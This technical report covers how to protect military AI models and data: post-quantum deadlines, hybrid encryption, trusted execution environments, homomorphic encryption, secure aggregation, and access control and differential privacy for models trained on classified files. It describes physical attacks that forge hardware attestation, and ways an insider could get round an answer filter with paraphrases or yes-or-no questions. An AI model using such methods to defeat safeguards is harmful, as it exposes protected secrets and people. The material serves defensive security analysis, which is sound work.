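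Otto also reports that an executive order in June moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. The 2035 date comes from a memorandum that President Biden issued in 2022, according to the law firm Skadden (2026). The order, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), applies the 2030 deadline only to key agreement on the most important civilian systems and allows another year for signatures. Vought keeps 2035 for the remaining civilian systems. Neither deadline applies to national security systems, for which the order requires only a yearly progress report from the NSA's director.

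The order may matter more to the companies that build military AI. It calls for a proposed rule, due by 19 December 2026, that would require certain federal contractors to comply with NIST's post-quantum standards by the end of 2030.

| | US national security systems | US civilian agencies | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest deadline | New commercial systems must support CNSA 2.0 from 1 January 2027 | Support for TLS 1.3 by 2 January 2030 | Plans and inventories by 2028 |
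| Most important systems | Phase out older systems that can't support the algorithms by 2030 | Key agreement by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 | Highest-priority work by 1 January 2031 |
| Remaining systems | Covered by the same policy | 2035 | 2035 |

Britain's NCSC initially responded to the lattice papers by advising organisations to continue on the existing schedule (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). After the American advisory, it called for urgent action by organisations with high-value data or critical systems but kept the 2031 date (KBY Technologies, 2026, *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*). Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, still recommended a measured approach for most users.

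The two countries differ more in the encryption strength they ask for than in their dates. The NCSC considers ML-KEM-768 suitable for most purposes, while the NSA chose the next size up, ML-KEM-1024. The NCSC's advice is for the whole economy, whereas CNSA 2.0 is meant to protect secrets that may have to be kept for decades. British and American forces that exchange model updates would need to agree to use ML-KEM-1024.

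### The dispute over hybrids

A hybrid, as the term is used here, combines two public-key methods so that an attacker must break both. The two machines agree on one secret with an elliptic curve, *s*<sub>1</sub>, and another with ML-KEM, *s*<sub>2</sub>. They then put both through a hash-based function to obtain the session key:

*K* = *H*(*s*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *s*<sub>2</sub>)

The symbol ‖ means the software joins the two secrets end to end. Someone who knows only one of them can't calculate *K*.

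The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein argues for this design in *Understanding lattice risks* (cr.yp.to blog, June 2026), which he wrote to oppose a proposed internet standard for using ML-KEM alone. Much of his case concerns faulty software. ML-KEM's reference software has needed three rounds of emergency patches against timing attacks, which use the time calculations take to learn about a key. Most other ML-KEM libraries have needed at least some of the same patches. These faults are outside the mathematics, so even a proof that lattices are secure wouldn't have prevented them.

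Bernstein also points out that attacks on lattices keep improving. In 2010, researchers proposed a lattice system with 256 dimensions and estimated that breaking it would take about 2<sup>150</sup> operations. Later papers each lowered such estimates slightly, and designers moved to much larger lattices. Attacks improved again in October and December 2025. Keeping an elliptic curve adds very little overhead, so he sees no reason to give up the extra protection.

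Bernstein designed a widely used elliptic curve and contributed to designs that competed with ML-KEM, so he has an interest in the outcome. But later work supports one of his warnings. Researchers had already found serious attacks on lattices with a single block, and he asked whether systems with several blocks would stay secure. The quantum algorithm that Anthropic published in November also works against several blocks, though breaking real keys with it would take an infeasible amount of resources.

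The NSA doesn't require hybrids. In its CNSA 2.0 FAQ, updated in December 2024, the agency says it is confident in the algorithms and doesn't need a second method for security. It accepts hybrids where a protocol can't work without one. It objects mainly to the complexity, because the extra code brings more faults and systems that adopt hybrids will later need another migration to remove the older algorithm. Vought lets civilian agencies choose, but calls hybrids "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap".

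Both sides worry about bugs, so the dispute depends partly on where the bugs are likely to be. If a flaw in the ML-KEM code leaks *s*<sub>2</sub>, the elliptic curve still protects the session. If the flaw lets an intruder take over the device, the elliptic curve doesn't help, and its code is one more place where such a flaw could occur. The ML-KEM code is newer, and most equipment will contain the elliptic-curve code anyway during the transition, which favours Bernstein's position for the next several years.

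CIRG encourages hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations, which need not include an elliptic curve. One candidate for the second half is HQC, which NIST selected in 2025 as a backup for ML-KEM. It relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices. The choice of partner matters most for secrets with a long life:

| What an enemy can break | ML-KEM alone | ML-KEM and an elliptic curve | ML-KEM and HQC |
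|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| ML-KEM | Readable | Safe | Safe |
| Both | Readable | Readable | Safe |

A quantum computer will eventually break the elliptic curve, so the curve protects recorded traffic only temporarily. That protection could end sooner if December's undisclosed discoveries affect 256-bit curves. Two post-quantum methods would much better protect an adapter trained on informants' reports, which may have to stay secret for 50 years. HQC's capsules are about 14 KB at its highest security level, which hardly matters beside a 200 MB file. But HQC isn't on the NSA's list, so American national security systems can't yet use it for this.

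Armed forces have another option that most internet users lack. A crew can load a random symmetric key into a drone while it is at the depot, and the drone's software can mix that key with the ML-KEM secret. An enemy would then have to both break ML-KEM and steal the loaded key. Somebody must still distribute and guard those keys, and the Walker case shows how that can fail. Vought advises civilian agencies to avoid protocols based on symmetric keys, but those agencies don't have vehicles that return regularly to a guarded depot.

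### Crypto-agility and its costs

Both the hybrid debate and the lattice papers point to a need for crypto-agility, the ability to replace a cryptographic algorithm quickly without rebuilding the system. Britain's NCSC says in *Cryptographic agility* (2026) that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to.

An agile system keeps its choice of algorithm in a settings file, so an administrator can change it without a new software release. The two ends of a link can also negotiate by exchanging lists of the algorithms they support, but an attacker who tampers with the lists may get both ends to settle on an old, weak method. Vought recommends devices that administrators can restrict to acceptable algorithms. A force can't fully apply that restriction until it retires its last old radio, because any still in use would lose contact.

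Post-quantum methods burden low-capacity radios the most. The table compares the data needed to open a session when each side sends a signature and a certificate. It assumes each certificate holds one public key and one signature, ignores other overhead, and uses a slow long-range radio link of 2,400 bits per second.

| | 384-bit elliptic curve | CNSA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Key agreement | 194 bytes | 3,136 bytes |
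| Signatures and certificates | 578 bytes | 23,692 bytes |
| Total | 772 bytes | 26,828 bytes |
| Time on the radio link | 2.6 seconds | 89 seconds |

A vehicle trying to stay hidden would have to transmit for a minute and a half before sending its first report. If both sides already stored each other's certificates, the time would fall to about 41 seconds. Longer sessions would make this delay less frequent, but a stolen session key would then expose more messages. The encrypted messages are no longer than before because they still use AES.

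A drone that can run an image recogniser can easily handle the extra calculation, since a modern processor completes an ML-KEM exchange in well under a millisecond. The fixed key in the chip and the testing and approval of each new cryptographic component are bigger obstacles. The June order directs NIST to speed up its approvals, but if approval takes a year, it matters little that engineers can replace an algorithm in a week.

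Satellites are the hardest systems to upgrade because most can't be reached to replace a chip. One launched in 2027 with a 15-year life would still be working in 2042, and its algorithms may have changed more than once by then. The NSA asks for spare processing power, memory and capacity for future algorithms, which a satellite's builders must pay for before anyone knows which algorithm will need them. Builders would also benefit from including a hash-based key for checking firmware, since every later upgrade depends on that check.

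In the NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the agency's Morgan Stern says the new algorithms can frequently run on hardware already in use. The War Department is looking for commercial encryption software that requires no hardware changes, with a target date of 31 December 2029, according to Executive Gov. Such software could protect a drone's radio link, but it can't replace an RSA key built into the drone's chip. Some equipment could therefore use post-quantum encryption for its messages while still accepting firmware with a forged signature.

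### When the drone opens the file

ML-KEM and AES protect an adapter only until the drone decrypts it to run the model, and they protect the recordings only until the depot's server decrypts them for training. An intruder who controls either machine can copy the decrypted data without breaking any encryption.

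## Protecting data while a model is computing on it

Three techniques limit what an intruder can copy. A trusted execution environment shields decrypted data inside a processor. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate on data without decrypting it, and secure aggregation lets devices contribute to a shared model without revealing their individual updates.

### Trusted execution environments

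A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory and shielded from the machine's operator. On a server it is usually a confidential virtual machine, a software computer whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the host system never holds. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes this as separating the company that runs the chip from the one that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. An agency that rents servers could keep the cloud company's administrators from reading its prompts, but it would have to trust the chip's maker. An armed force with its own data centre gains less because it is both customer and operator, though a TEE could still keep a hacker with a stolen administrator's password from reading its data.

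Large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA's protection for them works only alongside a TEE on the server's main processor. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, explain that a GPU has to hold data decrypted in its own memory to compute on it. The GPU protects that memory by blocking access from the rest of the server, and encryption protects data moving between the two processors.

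An agency needs evidence that these protections are switched on before it hands over a secret model. Attestation supplies it, in the form of a signed statement by the hardware of exactly which software it is running. Suppose the agency wants to use an adapter trained on informants' reports on a rented server. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out a procedure along these lines:

1. The agency builds and signs the software image that will run the model. It encrypts the adapter and puts the key in its own key store, with a policy that lists the software, firmware and hardware it will accept.
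2. The server's operator starts the image as a confidential virtual machine and puts the GPU into its protected mode.
3. A verifier sends the machine a fresh random number.
4. The main processor and the GPU each report fingerprints of what they have loaded. They sign these together with the random number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The GPU's signing key derives from a secret that the factory burned into the chip.
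5. The verifier traces each signature back to the manufacturer and compares the fingerprints with approved values. It rejects the machine if the firmware is unexpected, a security feature is off or the manufacturer has revoked a certificate.
6. If everything matches, the key store sends the adapter's key to the virtual machine over a secure channel.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the adapter in protected memory and passes it to the GPU over the encrypted connection.

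In the system that Gu and colleagues examined, the verifier consults NVIDIA's online services for approved values and revoked certificates. An isolated classified network can't reach those services. Intel offers a local verifier as an alternative to NVIDIA's cloud service, but administrators would presumably have to carry in updated lists by hand. An old list could miss a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA has since revoked.

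Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that the software is safe. If the approved software writes prompts to an unencrypted log, the machine will still pass attestation. Gu and colleagues also found smaller leaks on NVIDIA's H100. The host system could see some details of commands going to the GPU, and could estimate the size of large transfers from how long they took. The researchers couldn't fully assess the path that ordinary GPU programs use, because NVIDIA doesn't publish the software behind it.

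### How much protection slows a model

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) found that H100 GPUs answered queries 4 to 8 per cent more slowly with protection on, and that the slowdown shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200 by running the same work on one server with protection on and off.

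| Work on B200 GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Answering queries on one GPU, software adapted for protected mode | Under 1% |
| Answering queries on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Answering queries on eight GPUs, 2,048-token answers | About 3% |
| The same, 256-token answers | 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs with 16-bit numbers | 11–13% |
| Training on eight GPUs with 8-bit numbers | 24% |

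In protected mode, the GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed, and nearly all the delay comes from communication. Each command from the main processor takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which added 2.28 milliseconds per step. Grouping the commands removes most of this delay. The largest loss in the table occurs because standard software makes the GPU wait while each result travels back to the main processor, and a software change fixes that too. Training on several GPUs is harder to speed up because the GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results and must encrypt them.

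Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and the company's name suggests it has an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but Chrapek's results from ETH Zurich are of similar size. The slowdown is modest for periodic retraining, because at 13 per cent a six-day training run would take about 19 hours longer. Neither study tested whether the protection holds against an attacker.

### Physical attacks on the protection

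In 2025, researchers published WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three attacks that require physical access to a server. Each uses a small device inserted between the server's memory and its main board. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the first two applied to an older generation of its server processors, while TEE.fail extended the approach to newer ones, including the Xeon 6.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their device from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. These processors always encrypt the same data in the same way at a given memory location, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. The researchers used this weakness to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and other secret keys from a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD processor.

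An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign a report that describes an approved, protected machine while running something else, and the agency's key store would then send the adapter's key to the attacker's machine. Chuang and colleagues also passed off a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, so they could run AI workloads without protection while appearing to pass NVIDIA's checks.

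Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope because they design server TEEs for data centres and rely on the operator to keep intruders away from the hardware. That is reasonable for a guarded building, where an attacker would need to open a server, insert the device and control the operating system without anyone noticing. An enemy who has captured a server can do all this undisturbed in a laboratory. Yet suppliers promote TEEs for servers in remote places, where physical access is one of the main threats, according to an Ars Technica article, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

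Capturing a server doesn't automatically expose the model. If the server loses power, its temporary memory keys disappear and the disk holds only an encrypted file. To restart, the server has to pass attestation and fetch the file's key again, which the agency can refuse to release. Because every start requires a connection to the key store, this protection doesn't suit a drone that must restart at sea without contact.

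The more lasting danger is that an enemy could use one captured server to impersonate others. It could extract the server's attestation key and use it to request models from any key store it can reach over a network. Chuang and colleagues describe a countermeasure in which the customer approves individual processors known to be in secure locations. An armed force could keep such a list for every server it owns and remove a machine as soon as it goes missing. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption on existing processors with an update, so physical security will remain part of the protection while those processors are in service.

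### Homomorphic encryption

Fully homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the server's hardware with decrypted data. The owner encrypts the data, the server calculates on the encrypted numbers, and the owner decrypts the result. *FESC* (2026) gives the defining property as

Dec(Eval(*f*, Enc(*x*))) ≈ *f*(*x*)

Here Enc encrypts the data *x*, Eval computes *f* on the encrypted data, and Dec decrypts the result. The decrypted result only approximates *f*(*x*) because CKKS, the scheme usually chosen for neural networks, introduces small errors.

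A toy version shows how this can work. Suppose two ships want a shore server to add up the mines they have found, 2 and 3, without learning either number. They share a secret key, 997. To encrypt a number, a ship adds a random multiple of 997 and a small random multiple of 10:

- 2 becomes 12 × 997 + 20 + 2 = 11,986.
- 3 becomes 25 × 997 + 10 + 3 = 24,938.

The server adds the encrypted numbers and returns 36,924. A ship divides this by 997, which leaves a remainder of 35. The last digit of the remainder, 5, is the total. A key as small as 997 would be easy to guess, and real schemes use lattices instead.

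Multiplication also works, but only a limited number of times. The product of the two encrypted numbers leaves a remainder of 286 when divided by 997, and its last digit is correct, since 2 × 3 = 6. But the random part has grown from 20 and 10 to 280. Multiplying by the encrypted 3 again would push the result past 997, and the last digit of the remainder would be wrong. Real schemes have the same problem and deal with it through bootstrapping, a slow operation that reduces the random part so that the server can continue.

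A neural network needs billions of multiplications, as well as functions that CKKS can't calculate directly. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced those functions with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication. Their system took 366 seconds on one H100 to process a prompt of 128 tokens, which is shorter than a typical report paragraph. In November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for the same model and prompt length to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

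These times cover only reading the prompt, not writing an answer. Without encryption, an H100 can read all the weights of a model this size from memory in about 5 milliseconds and process such a prompt in perhaps 10, so encryption still makes the job roughly ten thousand times slower. Small models are more manageable under encryption. You et al. ran BERT-Base, an early language model with about 110 million weights, in 15 seconds on one H100. On an older A100 they needed 24.6 seconds, compared with 602 seconds reported for the earlier system whose method they used.

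Training would be much slower still. At 94.5 seconds per report, running the model once on 50,000 reports of 128 tokens would occupy an H100 for 55 days, not counting the time to calculate gradients. Fan and colleagues' system also keeps the weights unencrypted on the server, which makes many of the multiplications faster. After the first round of training on encrypted reports, the weights would depend on secret data, so they would have to stay encrypted too, and those multiplications would slow down.

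Current systems protect the user's question and the answer but not the model, because the server can read the weights. An agency could use such a system to send a secret question to a public model on someone else's server, but it couldn't safely put its own adapter there. Fan and colleagues also assume that the server follows the procedure correctly, so a hostile server might return a false answer.

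CIRG's reassuring estimate for Anthropic's quantum attack covered ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which use patterned lattices with several blocks. CKKS uses patterned lattices with a single block, so its strength needs a separate assessment before an agency relies on it for information that must stay secret for a long time.

### The DPRIVE programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to speed up homomorphic encryption with special chips. Its *DPRIVE* program aims to bring the encryption within a factor of ten of the speed of ordinary computing. In March 2021, DARPA announced four research teams, including one from Intel (DARPA, 2021).

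Intel has since demonstrated a chip, Heracles. The Tom's Hardware article *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it* reports that it ran seven basic operations 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Intel server processor. Both processors were working on encrypted data, so the comparison doesn't show how close Heracles comes to the speed of unencrypted computing. The published figures also don't include a complete language model, which would spend time moving data between operations as well.

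The chip uses up to 176 watts, needs liquid cooling and fits into a standard server as an extra card. It can't run an operating system or ordinary software. It would be better suited to a data centre that answers a limited set of encrypted queries, such as checking a name against a watch list, than to a vehicle.

### Secure aggregation

In federated learning, a server that sees one device's gradient may be able to reconstruct the data used to compute it. Secure aggregation prevents this by giving the server only the sum of all the devices' updates. Google researchers proposed the original protocol, in which the devices mask their updates with random numbers that cancel out in the sum.

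For example, three drones, A, B and C, might have updates of 4, 7 and 1 to a single weight. All arithmetic adds or subtracts hundreds until the result is between 0 and 99, so 212 becomes 12 and −107 becomes 93. Each pair of drones agrees on a random mask that the server doesn't know: 60 for A and B, 25 for A and C, and 83 for B and C. One drone in each pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

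| Drone | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 60 + 25 | 89 |
| B | 7 | − 60 + 83 | 30 |
| C | 1 | − 25 − 83 | 93 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 212, which becomes 12 |

The server obtains the sum of the updates, 12. It cannot infer anything about A's update from the number 89 alone, because the right masks could produce 89 from any update between 0 and 99.

A real update needs a mask for every weight, but each pair of drones can generate its masks from a short shared random seed. Pairs typically agree on the seed through Diffie-Hellman key exchange, according to *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021). Diffie-Hellman is one of the older public-key methods, so a military version would need to use ML-KEM instead.

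### When drones drop out or collude

If C loses contact before sending its number, the server has 89 + 30 = 119, which becomes 19. The updates from A and B add up to 11. The extra 8 is left over from the masks that A and B share with C, and in a real system a leftover like this would make the sum useless.

To prepare for this, each drone splits its seeds into pieces and gives one to each of the other drones. With enough pieces, the server can rebuild the missing drone's masks and subtract them, but fewer pieces reveal nothing. In the version that *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* describes, half of the devices have to supply pieces.

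The repair creates a new risk if C was only late. Once the server has rebuilt C's masks, it can remove them from the 93 when it arrives and read C's update of 1. *SAFELearning* (2021) explains that each device therefore adds a second, private mask. The other drones help the server remove either C's shared masks, if C has dropped out, or its private mask, if C is still taking part. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that this relies on the server being honest and consistent about who has dropped out. A server that reported C as missing to half the fleet and present to the other half might collect both kinds of mask, so the original protocol includes a round of consistency checks.

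Collusion is a problem even when every drone stays in contact. If an enemy controls the server and drone B, it can subtract B's update from the total and learn that A and C contributed 5 between them. If it also controls C, it can work out A's update exactly. In a fleet of 30 where 15 pieces are enough to rebuild a seed, a hostile server with the pieces from 15 captured drones could unmask every drone's update. Requiring more pieces makes this harder, but then fewer drones can drop out before the round fails.

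Drones that spend days underwater will normally drop out of the protocol at times. *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) shows that the running time of leading protocols rises quickly with the share of devices that drop out. The original protocol also takes five rounds of messages, each of which could reveal a drone's position. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) proposes a version that sets up the keys only once and is designed for devices that come and go. A navy could also wait until the drones return and run the protocol over a cable.

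The sum of the drones' updates can sometimes reveal what one drone sent. If drone A has found a new type of mine and the others have nothing to report, their updates may be close to zero, so the total is almost exactly A's update. *SAFELearning* notes that hiding individual updates also makes a malicious one harder to spot, because the server can't examine what each drone sent.

### Vehicle, command post and data centre

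| | Trusted execution environment | Homomorphic encryption | Secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it hides | Data and weights, from the machine's operator | The question and answer, from the server | Each device's update, from the server |
| What must be trusted | The chip's maker, the approved software and whoever guards the machine | The encryption scheme, and the server to calculate correctly | Enough devices not to collude, and the server to report dropouts honestly |
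| Cost | About 1–8% for queries and 11–13% for training, if well configured | Roughly 10,000 times slower for a language model | Extra messages, and failed rounds if too many devices drop out |
| Vehicle | Poor fit: server hardware, exposed to capture | Not practical | Possible with reliable links |
| Command post | Usable on a guarded server | Small calculations only | Can act as the server |
| Data centre | Ready | Small models and simple queries | Can act as the server |

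In a data centre, a trusted execution environment (TEE) is the only one of these methods that can protect the training of a large model on classified reports with tolerable computing overhead. It would be most useful where a commercial company operates the servers, because anyone with full control of the servers could otherwise read the reports.

A command post could carry a single protected server. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list the RTX Pro 6000 server card among the supported GPUs, along with server processors from Intel and AMD. Staff would need to switch the machine off before abandoning it, and headquarters would need to remove it from the list of approved processors. A post that is often out of contact could keep a copy of the model's key locally, but an enemy who overran the post might then recover the key.

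Data is hardest to protect on vehicles. The hardware in NVIDIA's list is for servers, and small, expendable drones are unlikely to carry it. Homomorphic encryption would also strain the radio link. With the settings that You and colleagues used, one encrypted input is roughly a megabyte or more, which would take about an hour to send at 2,400 bits per second. A drone's computer can handle secure aggregation, but this protects only what the drone sends, and anyone who takes the drone apart can still read the model's weights. For equipment that an enemy is likely to capture, it is safer to keep the most sensitive records out of the model's training data.

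## Limiting what a model learns and who can ask it

A model trained on classified data can leak secrets within the organization that uses it, even if no one steals the model. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military* recounts that Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned of this risk after the Pentagon's plan to train commercial models on such data became public. He was less worried about the data reaching the public than about a model revealing an operative's name to a part of the department that isn't supposed to know it.

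### An agent's name in an answer about parking

Suppose the brigade trains one language model on all its files up to Secret. The informant reports belong to a compartment that only six officers may read, and one report places the source Heron at the pump house on Thursday nights. A waterworks staff list, which everyone at headquarters may read, shows that Tomas Varga works there alone on those nights. If a transport officer outside the compartment asks where a convoy could park on Thursday, the model might answer that it should avoid the pump house because Varga meets patrols there. That answer would expose Varga as an informant to an officer who wasn't looking for a secret, even though no single document in the archive identifies him as Heron.

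The brigade could add a filter that blocks any answer containing a protected name. The filter would catch "Varga" but might miss "the man on the night shift", a translation or a name spelled backwards. An insider could also get around the filter with yes-or-no questions, such as whether Heron's surname begins with a letter before M. Twenty well-chosen questions can pick one person out of a million. The filter also needs a list of the names it protects, which gives an intruder another file to steal. An enemy who captures the weights can run the model without the filter.

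Leaving the informant reports out of training avoids these problems. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on text about biological threats. They flagged suspect documents by keyword, rechecked them with a small classifier in some runs, and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on what was left. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on biological threats, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

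*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the speed of relearning is an unreliable measure of what filtering removed. Rescaling some of the weights, without changing any of the model's answers, could make the unfiltered model relearn the subject more slowly than the filtered one. But the paper also proves that a model trained without the excluded records holds no information about them, as long as the remaining records are independent of them. An attacker can use public textbooks to reteach a model biology, but not an informant's name. Independence is harder to achieve in an archive, where a weekly summary may repeat what an excluded report contained.

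### Separate models, adapters and a searchable store

The most direct remedy is to train a separate model for each clearance level, using only the records that users at that level may read. Three levels need three models, but with ten compartments, officers could hold 1,024 combinations of permissions. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) treats separately trained models as the gold standard, but in its test with five sets of permissions, they required five times as much training as a single model. Fine-tuning an existing model would take less training, though someone would still have to test and store every version.

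Adapters reduce the computing required. The brigade can keep one base model frozen, train an adapter for each compartment, and have the server load only those that the user is cleared for. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 21 websites in place of compartments and measured perplexity, where lower is better. With access to all the adapters, a Llama 2 model had a perplexity of 2.4 on documents from these sites. When the software locked the adapter for the relevant site, perplexity rose to 15.2.

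An officer cleared for two compartments may gain little from loading both adapters. When Fleshman and colleagues combined the two most relevant adapters, the same model's perplexity was 19.5, worse than when the right adapter was locked. Roland and colleagues also found that adapters generally interfered with each other. Their alternative, GRAM, builds a removable module for each restricted subject into the model during its original training. In models with 800 million weights, modules for subjects such as virology and nuclear physics worked well together, and switching one off removed the model's knowledge of that subject about as well as never training on it.

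GRAM is less suitable for protecting a secret such as a name. In that experiment, training also updated the shared weights on about half of the batches of restricted text, so a secret could end up in the part of the model that every user loads. The experiment tested knowledge of broad subjects, where a small leak matters less. Training an adapter on a frozen base can't put a secret in the shared weights, because they never change.

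*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that knowledge in a language model is too entangled to divide by permission, and proposes steering the model's internal calculations instead. That argument applies more to splitting up a finished model than to using separately trained adapters, and steering leaves the secrets in the weights. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) does use separate adapters, but a small trained network chooses among them based on the user's key. An ordinary permission check outside the model would be easier to verify. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) objects on practical grounds that distributing adapters securely becomes unworkable as the number of access levels grows.

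Allies could use a similar design to share a model without pooling their files. In *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), each data owner trains a module alongside the same frozen public model and contributes only the module, which users can later switch off. The contributed weights can still leak a little of the owner's data. When prompted with the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents, a model trained on those documents reproduced 1.6 per cent of them almost exactly, compared with 0.7 per cent for the combined model and 0.1 per cent for a model not trained on them. Shi and colleagues advise owners of sensitive data to train their modules with differential privacy.

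A searchable store with access rules keeps the secrets out of the weights. The software checks the user's permissions for each document before any text reaches the model, so the transport officer's question can't retrieve Heron's file. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt. That is a weakness in a model meant to lack knowledge of biological threats, but the brigade needs this ability so that its six cleared officers can get full answers about Heron. The brigade must keep those answers out of later training data, because retraining the model on saved conversations would put Heron's identity into the weights.

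| | One model per clearance | One adapter per compartment | Searchable store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer cleared for several compartments | Needs a model trained for that combination | Loads several adapters, which may interfere | Searches every document he may read |
| Removing one report | Retrain every model that used it | Retrain one adapter | Delete the report and any logged copies |
| What a captured device exposes | Whatever its model memorised | Whatever the adapters on board memorised | The documents on board, if the enemy can decrypt them |
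| Teaching a new skill | Good | Good | Poor |

The brigade could combine the last two by keeping names, places and dates in the store and training adapters only on material that teaches a skill, such as recognising a launcher.

### Wrong labels and the Pentagon's pilot

All these methods can fail when documents are mislabelled. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish while trying to keep them from learning Spanish. When the filter missed even a few Spanish stories, the models' Spanish improved quickly. Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from their training data and scored how much the models learned about restricted subjects, on a scale where 1 means as much as a model trained on everything. Filtering and adapters both scored 0.85, because unlabelled restricted text went into the shared training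 data. GRAM scored 0.60, because much of what the model learned from the unlabelled text still went into the removable modules.

Strict filters also remove harmless documents. Shilov and colleagues note that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. If a filter performed equally well on an archive with 1,000 reports about informants, it would miss 20 of them and remove about 1,250 harmless reports. The risk would be modest if each missed report concerned a different person, because attackers rarely extract a secret that appears only once, but 20 missed reports about Heron would be much more dangerous.

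The Pentagon now wants AI to help assign these labels. On 5 October 2026 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a small trial, within six months, of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of tools developed by the Air Force. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions, which designated officials have historically made, according to DefenseScoop. In an August notice, the Air Force attributed high error rates and frequent over-classification to the existing manual process and cited a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

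An under-classified report can end up in the training data of a model whose users aren't cleared for it, while an over-classified one may never reach a model whose users need it. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce classification mistakes but could also produce them faster. He also warned that an enemy could piece together a secret from many separately released documents.

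Even an error rate of 0.1 per cent would put wrong labels on 140,000 pages of the backlog. The distribution of errors matters as much as the rate. Tired clerks tend to make scattered mistakes, whereas software that misreads one code name may mislabel every report containing it. The name would then appear many times in the wrong training set, and models are most likely to memorise text that is repeated. The pilot should therefore measure whether errors cluster around particular sources or programmes. The Pentagon hasn't said which AI models ACME will use.

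### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the damage when a sensitive record does get into the training data. To define it exactly, let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, *M* a training method that includes some randomness, and *S* any set of possible finished models. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

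A small ε means the model would have turned out much the same without the record. The second number, δ, allows for a small probability that this limit fails.

The inequality also limits membership inference. Here, *S* is the set of models for which an attacker's test concludes that Heron's report was in the training data. If the test wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of records that were not in the training data, it can correctly flag at most e<sup>ε</sup> × 0.1 per cent of training records, plus δ. With ε = 2, the limit is about 0.74 per cent, plus δ. At the same false-positive rate, the LiRA attack correctly flagged 8.4 per cent of training records for an image classifier trained without this protection.

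To achieve the guarantee, training software limits the length of each record's gradient and adds noise. Suppose training on one report would change two weights by (3, 4), and training on another would change them by (0.3, 0.4). These gradients have lengths of 5 and 0.5. If the maximum length is 1, the software shrinks, or "clips", the first to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the second unchanged. The sum is (0.9, 1.2). The software then adds random noise, perhaps (0.5, −0.7), to get (1.4, 0.5), and divides by the number of reports. Clipping prevents an unusual report from changing the weights much more than an ordinary one does, and the noise helps to hide whether the report was in the training data.

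In a large batch, patterns that many records share stand out above the noise. Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights, on batches of about 518,000 passages (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). A brigade with an archive of 50,000 reports, about a tenth of one such batch, would have to accept either a weaker privacy guarantee or more noise relative to the patterns its reports share.

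VaultGemma was trained with a differential privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup> for each passage of 1,024 tokens. The table compares its benchmark scores with those of two models trained without differential privacy.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
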